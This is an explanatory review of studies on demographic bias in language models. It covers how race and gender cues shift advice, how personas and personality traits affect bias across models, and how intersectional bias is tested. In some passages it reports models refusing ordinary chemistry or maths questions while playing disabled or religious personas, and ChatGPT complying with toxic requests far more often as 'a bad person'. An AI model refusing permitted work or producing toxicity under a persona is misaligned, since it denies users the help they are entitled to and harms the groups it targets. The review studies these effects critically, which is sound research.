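| Two datasets of conversations, same race | 0.92 |
| Names and labels, same race | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other cues, same race | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues, same race | 0.49 |
| Black and White users, same cue | 0.98 |

Across all pairs of different cues for the same race, the average was 0.66. How the prompt conveyed race therefore affected the pattern of shifts more than which race it conveyed. The results for gender were similar.

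### What the correlations leave out

A correlation stays the same if every value for one group changes by the same amount. If a model recommended $5,000 less to Black users than to White users on every salary question, the shifts for the two groups would still have a correlation of 1. The correlation of 0.98 is therefore not evidence of equal treatment.

The shifts also include effects unrelated to race. "User name is Tyrone" and "User name is Brian" both add a memory note and a name to the prompt, and any such addition may change the answer. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six cues in seven models. On a task about who was at fault in a personal dispute, adding any of the cues lowered accuracy, by up to seven points. An effect that all cues share raises the correlations between them. One remedy is to compare each cue with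 neutral text of the same kind instead of with no added text. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs each conversation that contains identity cues with one that has neutral filler in their place.

Chance also raises the correlations, because every shift subtracts the same no-cue answer. In each run, a model answered each question once without a cue but 100 times with Black names from each list. Suppose that the cues had no effect at all and the answers varied only at random. The average over 100 names would barely vary, so the shift would consist almost entirely of the random error in the single no-cue answer. Two lists of names share that error, and the correlation between their shifts would be

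1 / (1 + 1/100) ≈ 0.99

Here 1 is the random variance of a single answer, and 1/100 is the variance of an average of 100 answers. The observed correlation of 0.99 between lists of names is therefore weak evidence that different lists have the same effect.

The low correlations are better supported. Each question also came with 100 conversations by Black users from each dataset, so if chance were the only source of difference, names and conversations would again have a correlation of 0.99. The observed correlation is about 0.7, so names and conversations do affect different questions. The result for dialect is less clear because there was only one AAVE version of each question. Chance alone would lower the correlation between dialect and names to about 0.70, so noise probably explains part of the low average of 0.49, but not all of it.

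Weeber and colleagues report much higher correlations between different cues, from 0.91 to 0.96, but they correlated the answers themselves rather than the shifts each cue caused. A question that gets a "yes" without a cue usually still gets one with a cue, so the answers agree closely even when the cues have different effects.

### When the gap changes direction

Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, separately for each cue. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, this ratio ranged from 0.959 to 1.024. For the same questions, the model was more likely to give the favourable answer to Black users with some cues and to White users with others, which is a crossover interaction between group and cue.

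The gaps are small in absolute terms. In a smaller repeat test, GPT-5.2 answered "yes" to between 27% and 38% of the legal questions, depending on the cue. At those rates, the most extreme ratios correspond to gaps of at most about 1.6 percentage points in favour of White users and 0.9 in favour of Black users.

At least two cues gave clearly opposite results in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. But some of these reversals hardly matter. Llama's ratios for legal advice ran from 0.950 to 1.000, and GPT-5.2's for salaries from 0.999 to 1.018. An auditor who used only one cue would have concluded that the model favours Black users, favours White users or treats both groups equally. Of 71 such conclusions, 23 differed from the one that most cues supported.

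*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports a much larger reversal in how 19 models judged people from short texts. One experiment put Black or White names into the same biographical sketches, and another presented the same personal introductions in standard English and AAVE. On average, Black names raised the share of people the models called hireable by 3 percentage points, while AAVE lowered it by 30. All 19 models showed both effects. An auditor who tested only names would have concluded that the models favour Black applicants.

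Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models not to penalise Black names, because that bias is easy to spot, but have done little to reduce the penalty for dialect. The results fit this explanation but don't test it. The two experiments also used different texts, with only 15 pairs of introductions for dialect, so the difference between 3 and −30 points is not purely an effect of the cue.

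Cues also differ in how often they reveal any gap. Weeber and colleagues tested each cue for differences by gender, ethnicity and age on eight tasks, making 24 comparisons per cue. A label in the user's message, such as "I am" followed by the group, produced statistically clear differences in 20 comparisons. A name in the system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede the conversation, did so in one. Real conversations did so in nine, and another cue produced the same pattern of differences in only two of those nine.

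Labelling an identity explicitly can exaggerate bias, but it can also trigger safeguards that hide bias, and there is evidence for both. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested how strongly models associate a Dutch street language with the names of people from migrant families, and found that naming the language and the ethnicity explicitly made the association stronger. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that stating the dialect also tended to increase bias against African American Vernacular English (AAVE), contrary to earlier work. In *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a test of AI tutors, names had a larger effect than labels in Llama 3.1 8B but a smaller one in GPT-5-mini.

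### Why cues for the same group differ

One explanation is that models do not always connect the cue with the group. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess each user's race from the prompt, with "Black", "White" and "Unknown" as the options. The table shows how often the models answered "Black" when the prompt contained a cue for Black users.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
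|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Names, by list | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Conversations, by dataset | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

These figures may understate how much identity information the models detect. The instructions were to go by language patterns in the US population in uncertain cases, which could favour "White". A model's stated guess also doesn't directly measure what influences its advice.

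The guesses predicted some of the advice. Llama answered "yes" to health questions 5 percentage points more often when it guessed that a user was Black than when it guessed White, after adjusting for the question, the reading level and the race the cue was meant to convey. The intended race made a difference of only 0.4 points. But GPT-5.2's guesses had no detectable effect on its health or legal advice after the same adjustments.

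GPT-5.2 recognised Black users four times as often from one list of names as from another, yet the lists produced almost identical shifts. This is another sign that the shifts had little to do with race.

The other explanation is that cues also change other features of the prompt, such as its length and reading difficulty. Tonneau and colleagues measured reading difficulty with the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which uses sentence and word length to estimate the American school year needed to read a text. Questions without a cue had an average grade of 6. Adding a conversation raised the grade by about 5 and made the prompt four to seven times as long, while AAVE lowered the grade by 0.65. With Llama, each additional grade was associated with a drop of 1.3 percentage points in "yes" answers to health questions. Five grades would therefore correspond to a drop of about 6 points, slightly more than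 the difference linked to the model's guess about race. With GPT-5.2, prompts that were harder to read got slightly more "yes" answers.

*It's How You Ask* (2026) tested prompts with wording typical of women or of men, and paired each style with a request to sign off with a woman's or a man's name. The wording changed the models' output more than the name did, although the name is the more explicit signal of gender.

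In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) placed advice questions after thousands of real conversations and found that the conversation's topic predicted the advice better than the user's group did. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about looking for a job. Where salaries differed clearly between groups, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged only $360, while salaries differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

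They also compared pairs of users whose group and topic each either matched or differed. With Gemma 3 12B, the two users' recommended salaries differed by $1,494 on average when both matched, $1,508 when only the group differed, $1,678 when only the topic differed, and $1,681 when both differed. Nearly all of the added difference came from the topic. Topic and group hardly interacted, with a two-way contrast of −$11 (1,681 − 1,678 − 1,508 + 1,494).

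### Formats for playing a persona

All of these studies describe the user or another person, but Lutz and colleagues studied prompts that ask the model to simulate someone. They reviewed 47 papers and sorted the prompts along two dimensions. Role adoption is how the prompt assigns the part, which can be directly ("You are"), in the third person ("Think of") or as an interview. Demographic priming is how the prompt conveys the group, which can be with a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"), a plain label ("a Hispanic woman") or a structured label like an entry on a form ("a person of gender 'female'"). Of the 47 papers, 30 used the direct format and four used the interview, while 26 used plain labels and four used names.

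Lutz and colleagues tested all nine combinations, each in two wordings, on five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles as members of 15 groups, each pairing one of five ethnicities with one of three genders. They also answered 100 survey questions as members of eight of those groups.

The main measure of stereotyping was the number of "marked" words, which a model uses significantly more often for a group than for White or male personas. Typical examples were "resilience" for Black personas and "heritage" for most non-White personas. Many such words reduce a person to their group, though they are not always stereotypes.

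Using surnames instead of plain labels lowered the average number of marked words by 4 (OLMo 2 7B) to 19 (Gemma 3 27B). The interview lowered it by 4 to 15 compared with "You are". Switching from "You are" to "Think of" had no consistent effect. Surnames and interviews also reduced specific stereotypes in every model: resilience for Black personas, religion for Middle Eastern ones, heritage for all groups except White people, and a focus on gender identity for nonbinary ones. The differences between groups in the number of marked words shrank as well.

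A further problem with Hispanic personas was that the models often wrote the self-descriptions in another language, although the prompt was in English. The figures for OLMo 2 32B are below.

| Role adoption | Plain label | Surname |
|---|---|---|
| "You are" | 72.2% | 0% |
| "Think of" | 98.8% | 0% |
| Interview | 0% | 0% |

When a prompt uses "You are" with a plain label, replacing the label with a surname removes the problem, and so does replacing "You are" with an interview. Adding the two effects would predict a rate of −72.2% for both changes together, which is impossible. The interaction of 72.2 points arises only because the rate cannot fall below zero.

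For the survey questions, Lutz and colleagues measured the distance between each model's answers and those of real Americans in the same group. Zero means identical distributions, and random answers score 0.25. With plain labels, the best model, OLMo 2 7B, scored 0.14 in the "You are" format and 0.12 in the interview format. The interview format improved the match in four of the five models. Surnames improved it in one, worsened it in another and made no clear difference in the other three.

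Surnames therefore reduced stereotyping without generally making the survey answers more realistic. This may be because surnames convey the group less clearly. Some surnames intended as Black American led the models to describe French people, such as a Mr. Jeanbaptiste from Paris. A model that doesn't connect a name with a group is less likely to stereotype the person, so a low bias score with names can result from a weak cue rather than a fairer portrayal.

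That explanation doesn't work for the interview, which reduced stereotyping even when it stated the group openly. But the interview also often led Gemma to refuse the role or describe itself as an AI, in up to 100% of responses for some groups. Lutz and colleagues removed these responses before measuring stereotypes.

### Whether different cues should agree

One could argue that different cues need not give the same result, because they correspond to different situations. A user who writes "I am 70" before a medical question may want advice suited to that age, while a user who enters a name in the account settings isn't asking for anything. Weeber and colleagues suggest that models treat a label in the user's message as a signal to personalise the answer. On this view, the findings that models favour Black names and penalise AAVE don't conflict, because they describe reactions to different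 cues. Tonneau and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that models have no single response to race that every cue should reveal.

This reply is reasonable, but it limits the conclusions a study can support. A test that uses only names can show how the model treats those names, but concluding that the model favours Black applicants requires further evidence.

The right cue also depends on the question. A tester who wants to know whether a model reacts to race itself needs a cue that the model recognises, and has to keep the topic and reading level the same. Testing whether one group gets worse advice in practice requires realistic conversations, including that group's usual topics. For instance, Neplenbroek and colleagues found that younger users talked about job searches more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. Holding the topic constant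 would remove part of a gap that those users experience. Tonneau and colleagues recommend both realistic cues and controls for the features that come with them, but the two recommendations conflict here.

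## Why the same persona has different effects in different models

Early research on personas tested one model at a time. In *Toxicity in CHATGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) told ChatGPT to speak exactly like 90 different personas, including dictators, journalists and "a good person". They asked it to comment on countries, religions, professions and other subjects, mostly with prompts such as "Say something bad about" followed by the subject. An automatic classifier rated the toxicity of each reply from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept the highest of five ratings. These highest ratings averaged 0.11 without a persona, 0.06 for "a good person" and 0.62 for "a bad person". ChatGPT complied with 13% of requests for toxic comments when it had no persona and 96% when it spoke as "a bad person".

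Deshpande and colleagues also found that some races attracted three times as much toxicity as others, whichever persona ChatGPT was given. But an experiment on one model cannot show whether a persona's effect carries over to other models. In the salary study by Keita and colleagues, the direction of a persona's effect depended on the model, although that effect was on the average salary, not on bias.

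### Six personality traits in three models

In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) tested whether giving a model a kinder personality makes it fairer. They used HEXACO, a psychology framework with six personality traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. Each of their twelve personas had a high or low level of one trait. The low-agreeableness persona, for example, "holds grudges" and "feels anger readily". They gave the personas to GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and LLaMA-3.1-8B and measured bias with multiple-choice questions, free text and word association.

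The multiple-choice questions were ambiguous items from BBQ, to which the right answer is always "unknown". The score is

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2S − 1)

where S is the share of errors that follow the stereotype. The second factor is 1 if all the errors follow the stereotype, 0 if half do and −1 if none do. The first factor reduces the score when the model makes few errors. Suppose a model answers 30 questions and gets 9 right, and 18 of its 21 errors follow the stereotype. Its accuracy is 0.3 and S is 18/21, which gives a score of 0.5, or 50 on the percentage scale that Feng and colleagues use. Subtracting the 3 answers that go against the stereotype from the 18 that follow it, and dividing by 30, gives the same result.

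The models' bias scores differed a lot even without a persona. GPT-4o-mini scored zero on gender, race and sexual orientation, but 70 on physical appearance and 46.7 on socioeconomic status. DeepSeek's bias was mostly about age, where it scored 60. LLaMA scored 20 on gender, 30 on sexual orientation and 86.7 on physical appearance.

None of the twelve personas consistently reduced these scores, and the low-trait personas caused the largest increases. With the low-honesty persona, LLaMA scored 100 on both physical appearance and socioeconomic status. Its average over the eleven categories was 54.5, the highest for any combination of model and persona.

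The models' different starting points alone can produce an interaction between persona and model. A persona that raised both GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA to 100 on physical appearance would add 30 points for GPT-4o-mini and 13.3 for LLaMA, only because LLaMA started closer to the limit.

Small differences in these scores may also be noise. Feng and colleagues report no confidence intervals for this test, but all the scores they quote are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about thirty questions per category. If so, changing one answer from "unknown" to the stereotype adds 3.3 points, and GPT-4o-mini's score of 70 has a 95% interval of roughly ±16 points.

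### Whether agreeable and honest personas reduce bias

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, seem to contradict this. They used the same six traits, benchmark and formula in a much larger test of 29,246 ambiguous questions, and concluded that adjusting traits such as agreeableness can effectively reduce bias. The table shows the bias scores, in percent, averaged over eleven categories.

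| Persona | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.55 | 1.50 | −0.07 |
| High agreeableness | 0.54 | 1.54 | −0.36 |
| Low agreeableness | 3.39 | 6.41 | 1.85 |
| High honesty-humility | 0.72 | 1.50 | −0.17 |
| Low honesty-humility | 2.49 | 2.72 | −0.39 |

Wang and colleagues measured a trait's effect by comparing its high and low levels. In Llama, the agreeable persona scored almost 5 points below the disagreeable one. But a company deciding whether to add an agreeable persona needs to compare it with no persona. Against that baseline, Llama's score did not fall, GPT-4o-mini's fell by 1 point, and Qwen's, already below zero, fell by 0.3. The disagreeable persona raised bias, which accounted for nearly all of the difference between the two personas in Llama and Qwen and most of it in GPT-4o-mini.

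The two studies' results therefore agree more than their conclusions do. In both, unpleasant personas tended to raise bias, while pleasant ones did little to lower it.

In these figures, the size of a persona's effect also depends on the model. Low agreeableness added more than twice as many points in Llama (4.9) as in GPT-4o-mini (1.8) or Qwen (1.9).

Averages over categories can hide larger differences. Llama's average score was 1.50 both without a persona and with the honest persona, yet the honest persona raised its disability score from 6.0 to 12.6. The same persona lowered the disability score from 4.6 to 3.9 in GPT-4o-mini and from 6.0 to 2.8 in Qwen. This apparent reversal between models is one striking case out of 396 combinations of persona, category and model, and Wang and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals.

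The two studies did get different bias scores for GPT-4o-mini without a persona. On physical appearance, it scored 0.76 in Wang and colleagues' study and 70 in Feng and colleagues' study. On socioeconomic status, it scored −6.6 and 46.7, respectively. These differences are far larger than any persona's average effect in the table. Both studies set the temperature to zero. The researchers may have used different questions or prompt wordings, or interpreted the answers differently, but neither paper contains enough information to identify the cause.

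Personality may matter more in stories than in multiple-choice answers. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) found that several traits, including agreeableness and honesty-humility, affected gender stereotyping in stories more than the persona's stated gender did.

### A kinder tone and the gap between groups

For their free-text test, Feng and colleagues had the models continue sentences about people and groups, such as the opening of an actor's biography. A program scored the tone of each text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). To measure bias, they averaged the scores for each group, then averaged the absolute differences between all pairs of groups. They call the result the between-group sentiment gap.

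Suppose a model's texts have an average tone score of 0.5 when they are about men and 0.3 when they are about women, and a cheerful persona raises these scores to 0.8 and 0.6. The score for women has doubled, but the gap is still 0.2. An auditor who looked only at the texts about women would conclude that the persona had reduced bias.

The personas in the experiment mostly had this kind of effect. They often made the tone more positive for all groups together, and in many cases both the high and the low level of a trait did so. Feng and colleagues calculated 144 changes in the gap, one for each persona in each model for gender, race, religion and political ideology. Only a small minority had a 95% interval that excluded zero, and about seven would do so by chance if no persona had any effect.

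In GPT-4o-mini, the agreeable persona reduced the gap between races from 0.15 to 0.04, while the highly emotional persona increased the gap between religions from 0.08 to 0.18. The models differed most clearly with the disagreeable persona, which raised LLaMA's gender gap from 0.06 to 0.36 but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 0.17 to 0.13 and hardly changed DeepSeek's.

Each of those gender gaps comes from only 100 texts. The change in LLaMA is 0.34 larger than the change in GPT-4o-mini, with an uncertainty of about ±0.34, roughly calculated from the published intervals. The apparent interaction is therefore barely distinguishable from chance, and the evidence for it is weaker still because it is the most striking of many comparisons.

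A persona's measured effect also depends on the scoring method. Feng and colleagues used a judge model to rescore the tone of 3,900 of the texts. The two methods agreed on whether a persona made the tone more or less positive in 76% of cases, but they agreed on whether it widened or narrowed the gap in only 54%.

Personas changed scores least on the word-association test. The model had to assign each word in a list, such as "criminal" or "innocent", to one of two groups, such as Black or White people. A score of 1 means that every negative word went to the marginalised group and every positive word to the other. Without a persona, the three models had average scores of 0.98, 1.00 and 0.93. Most personas did not change these scores, which could barely rise but could have fallen a lot.

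Feng and colleagues conclude that personas alter the surface of a model's output more than its underlying associations. This is plausible, but the tests also differ in format. In the word test, the model must assign every word, so a score near 1 does not show that it endorses the association.

### The same instruction can create different characters

The same persona has different effects partly because the same instruction produces different personalities in different models. Feng and colleagues gave each persona a standard 100-item questionnaire. Most instructions changed the intended trait, but they also changed other traits, and did so differently in each model. Instructing LLaMA to be highly conscientious changed its conscientiousness score by less than a hundredth of the standard deviation among people.

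Feng and colleagues also compared how the six traits correlate with one another in models and in people. The patterns of correlations in two samples of people had a correlation of 0.56 with each other. The correlation between the human and model patterns was 0.43 for DeepSeek and 0.06 for LLaMA. An instruction to be agreeable could therefore make one model gentle and another both gentle and timid. They did not test whether these side effects explain the differences in bias.

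Training is another possible reason. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, studied seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further to follow instructions. The researchers changed 57 persona attributes, such as tolerance for risk, one at a time and measured how far each change shifted the log-odds of choosing one of two answers.

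Further training multiplied the average size of persona effects by 0.76 to 4.96, depending on the pair. It could strengthen some effects and weaken others in the same model. In OLMo-3, the first stage of training strengthened the effect for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but it weakened the effect of the persona's gender in all three tasks.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the pattern from one pair of models helps to predict the pattern in another. For each attribute, they calculated how much training had multiplied its effect in the first pair. They applied these multipliers to the base model of the second pair, with one adjustment for overall strength, and compared the predicted effects with those in the trained model. In 40 of the 42 possible transfers, these predictions were less accurate than those from a single multiplier for all attributes, and in 29 the difference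 was statistically clear. A more flexible way of using the first pair's pattern avoided this loss of accuracy but brought no clear benefit.

Persona effects carried over between models better than the changes from training did. When Zhou and colleagues predicted the effects in one trained model directly from those in another, the squared error was typically 47% lower than if they had assumed no effect. Predicting them by scaling the effects in the model's own base version lowered the error by 62% to 79%. Knowing how a persona affects one model therefore helps predict its effect in another, but it doesn't replace testing the model a company will use. The study measured choices about opinions, decisions and social judgements, not bias scores, so bias may carry over more or less than these effects did.

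The effect of personas on accuracy can also differ between models. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested models on questions about a Nigerian culture, both with no persona and with each of ten personas. On average, personas raised LLaMA 3.1 8B's accuracy by 10.4 points and GPT-4o mini's by 1.6. In three other models, no persona made a statistically clear difference.

### Personas with the same direction in five models

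*Invisible Influences* (Arimanda, Mukund and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for every combination of six personas, five prompts and five models, so its data can show an interaction directly. Three personas were marginalised, such as a Black woman with a disability in corporate America. The paper classes the other three as structurally advantaged, including a young male gamer and a conservative immigrant father. The prompts were general questions, such as what makes someone suitable for a leadership role.

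The scores come from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of words or texts. Texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, so researchers can calculate how closely a text about a group resembles one about a quality such as leadership. Arimanda and colleagues did this with three established tests. Their amplification score is

amplification = association score with the persona − association score without it

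averaged over the three tests. It measures how far the persona moves the association, whatever its level was before.

Across all prompts and models, all 75 scores for marginalised personas were negative and all 75 for advantaged personas were positive. The models differed only in the size of the effect. The gap between the average scores for advantaged and marginalised personas was 0.25 for GPT-4o, 0.20 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.15 for both Claude 4.0 Sonnet and Gemma-3n, and 0.12 for LLaMA-4.

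Some of these differences exceed the variation between prompts. GPT-4o's figure is 0.12 higher than LLaMA-4's, with a 95% interval of about 0.06 to 0.19 if the five prompts are treated as a sample. DeepSeek-R1's figure is 0.08 higher than LLaMA-4's, but its 95% interval is −0.04 to 0.20, which includes zero. The interval for GPT-4o and LLaMA-4 is somewhat too narrow because their difference is the largest of ten possible comparisons.

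The differences are harder to compare with random variation between repeated answers. Arimanda and colleagues generated five answers to each prompt and defined "volatility" as the spread of those answers' scores. But the published volatility figures largely match the spread between the five prompts, which is a different quantity.

It is also unclear whether the score measures bias. The paper describes positive association scores as stereotypical in one place and anti-stereotypical in another. A model playing a disabled woman is also likely to write about disability, which could change the similarity between texts without any change in bias. The words that most influenced GPT-4o's scores included "immigrant", "disability", "gay" and "rural", which all describe the personas. The researchers have not yet compared the scores with human judgements. The best-supported finding is that these personas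 shifted the content of the answers in the same direction in all five models.

### Separating model choice from prompt design

A much larger study, *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the model or the prompt matters more by having 43 models recommend scholars. The persona was either a PhD student looking for an adviser or a director looking for staff, in one of five countries. The prompt was in English, German or Spanish and asked for 1, 5 or 10 names in a given field and at a given level of seniority. Each model received all 2,160 combinations ten times, for a total of 928,800 queries.

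For every outcome, the researchers calculated the share of variation associated with each factor, using a version of eta squared that corrects for the number of settings. In the table, ethnic diversity measures how ethnically varied the recommended scholars are, and parity measures how closely they match the actual mix of scholars. Both measures rely on a program that estimates gender or ethnicity from names.

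| Outcome | Model | Persona's country | Persona's role | Number of names | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable answer | 41% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 57% |
| Gender parity | 4% | 2% | 0% | 16% | 76% |
| Ethnic parity | 7% | 10% | 0% | 8% | 75% |
| Ethnic diversity | 2% | 24% | 0% | 1% | 73% |

The model largely determined whether the answer was usable, while the prompt had more influence on who appeared in it. Personas in Japan, for example, received the least ethnically diverse lists. Part of the effect of list length is arithmetical, since a single name cannot match the mix of a whole population.

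The country gives the model a character, but it can also suggest what the user wants. A PhD student in Japan may well want an adviser there, so the model could be making a reasonable guess about the request.

The analysis does not show whether a persona has the same effect in all 43 models. It assumes that every score is a sum:

score = baseline + effects of the prompt factors + effect of the model + remainder

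The remainder includes any interaction between persona and model, along with random variation between runs. A small share for the model therefore doesn't show that prompt effects are largely independent of the model, although Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues treat it as a sign of this. Suppose the PhD student persona raised ethnic diversity by 10 points in half of the models and lowered it by 10 in the other half. The persona's role would have a share of zero, and the model could too, even though the role changed diversity in every model. Because each prompt was run ten times, the data could be used to estimate such interactions separately.

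### New releases and a persona that may have increased bias

Companies often keep a persona when they move to a newer model, but the new model may start from a different level of bias. In the Persona Brainstorm Audit, Cao and colleagues' test with invented people, a score of 0 means no association between two attributes and anything above 1 counts as very high. The average score over sixteen pairs of attributes was 0.80 for GPT-3.5, 0.71 for GPT-4, 0.68 for GPT-4o, 0.84 for GPT-4.1 and 0.95 for GPT-5. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in the GPT-5 family, scored 0.71, the same as GPT-4.

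Cao and colleagues also tested whether a persona changes these scores by telling models to act as an expert user-experience researcher. They found no statistically significant difference for any of the sixteen pairs and concluded that the role does not significantly affect bias. However, they describe the test as one for a reduction in bias, which suggests it was one-sided. In such a test, a p-value near 0 is evidence that bias fell, and one near 1 is evidence that it rose. If the role had no effect, about half of the p-values should be below 0.5, but all sixteen were between 0.60 and 1.00, and the one for ethnicity and interests was 0.997. If the test was one-sided, the role probably strengthened some of the associations.

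The test also averages over models, so it could miss a role that raises bias in some and lowers it in others. For the association between sexual orientation and education, the model rankings with and without the role had a correlation of −0.23. The ranking was much more stable when only the number of invented people changed, with a correlation of 0.71. The negative correlation could reflect an interaction between role and model, but the newest models all score between 0.46 and 0.58 on this association with the standard prompt, so small changes can reorder them.

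## Personas that combine several identities

A persona can combine several identities, such as a religious Asian person or a physically disabled woman. In one of the first experiments on such personas, combining two identities that each made a model's answers worse did not make them even worse.

### Single and compound personas in ChatGPT

In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) told ChatGPT-3.5 to adopt 19 personas, including an Asian person, an atheist and a lifelong Republican. They then gave it questions from 24 datasets on subjects such as law, chemistry, ethics and programming, and compared its accuracy with that of a persona described only as "Human". None of these identities should make the model worse at chemistry, but the physically disabled and religious personas each lowered accuracy by more than 35% overall. The religious persona's largest loss was 69%,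 in college chemistry. The man, woman and Caucasian personas showed no statistically clear loss.

Many of the errors were refusals, such as "as a physically-disabled person, I am unable to perform mathematical calculations". Refusals made up 58% of the errors for the physically disabled persona and 49% for the religious one. The loss of accuracy also depended on the model. Of the 12 personas that Gupta and colleagues tried on other models, ten lowered Llama 2's accuracy, while only five made a clear difference to GPT-4-Turbo's.

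They then gave ChatGPT-3.5 thirteen compound personas, each made of two identities. Eight of these joined one of the five least affected personas (man, woman, Caucasian, Asian and Obama supporter) with a more affected one. In each of the eight, the compound's accuracy was between those of its two parts. For example, the model did better as a physically disabled man than as a physically disabled person, but worse than as a man. When each part caused a large loss of accuracy on its own, the compound did better than either. For example, the physically disabled religious persona was more accurate than both the physically disabled persona and the religious one.

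The persona that combined "physically disabled" and "religious" lost less accuracy than either identity alone, so the losses did not simply accumulate. Each identity alone lowered accuracy by at least 35%. If the losses added, the combination would lose at least 70%. If they compounded, it would keep at most 0.65 × 0.65, or 42%, and lose at least 58%. Adding "religious" to the human baseline lowered accuracy, while adding it to "physically disabled" raised it, which is a crossover interaction.

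The eight in-between results also don't fit addition, though less obviously. The man persona had almost no effect by itself, so if the effects simply added up, a physically disabled man would do about as badly as a physically disabled person. A result in between looks more like an average of the two personas than a sum of their effects.

Gupta and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that when only one of the identities triggers biased reasoning on a question, the other limits it. Refusals caused about half of the errors for both the disabled and the religious persona, so the compound description may also have helped by triggering fewer refusals because it is less familiar. The compound experiment covers only one model from 2023, and the gap between able-bodied and disabled personas was already much smaller in GPT-4-Turbo.

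Adding a profession to the persona had a far larger effect. On world history, ChatGPT-3.5 was 70.6% less accurate as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied person, but only 2.5% less accurate as a physically disabled historian than as an able-bodied historian. In law, making the persona a lawyer reduced the gap from 41.7% to 0.5%. Adding the phrase "who is an expert in the subject" did not help in history, where the gap was still 76.0%. The profession and the disability clearly interact, because the same disability reduces accuracy much less when the persona is also a historian or a lawyer.

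### When a worse result is plain addition

Most audits of combined identities report the opposite pattern, in which a combination fares worse than each of its parts, and they often cite this as evidence of intersectional bias. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who introduced the idea of intersectionality, wrote in 1989 that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". Exceeding the sum of the two effects is a stricter test than exceeding either one.

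Rahul and colleagues call the weaker test the single-attribute criterion and show that two biases can meet it just by adding together. In their example of the Muslim woman, the shifts of 3 points on anxiety and 4 on depression are at right angles, so she is 5 points from the reference, a Hindu man. This distance is greater than the larger single shift, so an auditor using the criterion would report intersectional bias.

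This happens for most pairs of shifts. Write a for the longer shift and b for the shorter one. If the effects add, the combination is at a + b, and the squared distances differ by

‖a + b‖² − ‖a‖² = ‖b‖² + 2(a · b)

The term a · b is positive when the two shifts point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposing directions. The whole expression is negative only if a · b is negative enough to outweigh ‖b‖². For two shifts of equal length, that requires an angle of more than 120 degrees. At any smaller angle, the combined shift is larger than either shift alone, even without any interaction.

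The criterion can also miss real interactions. Suppose the model moves the Muslim woman 1.5 points away from the sum. If this shift points the same way as the sum, her distance rises from 5 to 6.5. If it is at a right angle to the sum, the distance is √(25 + 2.25), or about 5.2, so an interaction of the same size barely changes it. Rahul and colleagues argue that the right-angle case is the closest to what intersectionality theory is about, because the combination then has an effect that neither identity has alone.

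Shifts in opposite directions can hide an interaction. If being Muslim lowered anxiety by 4 points instead, adding the two shifts would put the Muslim woman at −1 (3 − 4). If an interaction moved her to −2.5, her distance from the reference would more than double, but she would still be closer to it than a Muslim man at −4.

### Testing against the additive prediction

Rahul and colleagues therefore built a test called Addis, which compares each combination of identities with the sum of its parts. They applied it to their 10,000 invented Indian people, each with a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, social class, religion and caste. Models rated each person on 82 questionnaire items, which combine into nine scores: five personality traits, enjoyment of thinking, empathy, anxiety and depression. The researchers tested 738 subgroups of at least 50 people, each made up of everyone who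 shared two identities, such as transgender and queer.

The test has four steps.

1. **Predict each person's scores by addition.** A regression gives every value of every attribute its own effect and contains no interaction terms:

   predicted scores = constant + gender + age + orientation + class + religion + caste

   Including all six attributes prevents a false alarm when, for instance, a subgroup happens to contain more poor people than usual.

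2. **Measure how far the subgroup is from the prediction.** The remainder is a person's actual scores minus the predicted ones. Averaging the remainders over a subgroup cancels most of the random variation. The length of this average, across all nine scores together, is the additive residual distance.

3. **Work out how large that distance could be by chance.** Addis keeps each person's predicted scores but reverses the sign of the remainder for a random half or so of the people. An interaction pushes everyone in a subgroup the same way, so the random reversals cancel it, while the separate effects of each identity stay in place. Repeating this 2,000 times shows what distances to expect if identities matter but don't interact.

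4. **Allow for the number of tests.** At the usual 5% threshold, 738 separate tests would produce about 37 false alarms. Addis puts large and small subgroups on a common scale and records the largest value in each of the 2,000 artificial datasets. It flags a real subgroup only if its value exceeds 95% of those maxima, which should keep the probability of even one false alarm at about 5%.

The third step differs most from common practice. Many audits instead shuffle identity labels among people, which removes both the separate effect of each identity and any interaction between them. A subgroup that stands out against the shuffled data is therefore evidence that identity matters, but not that the identities interact.

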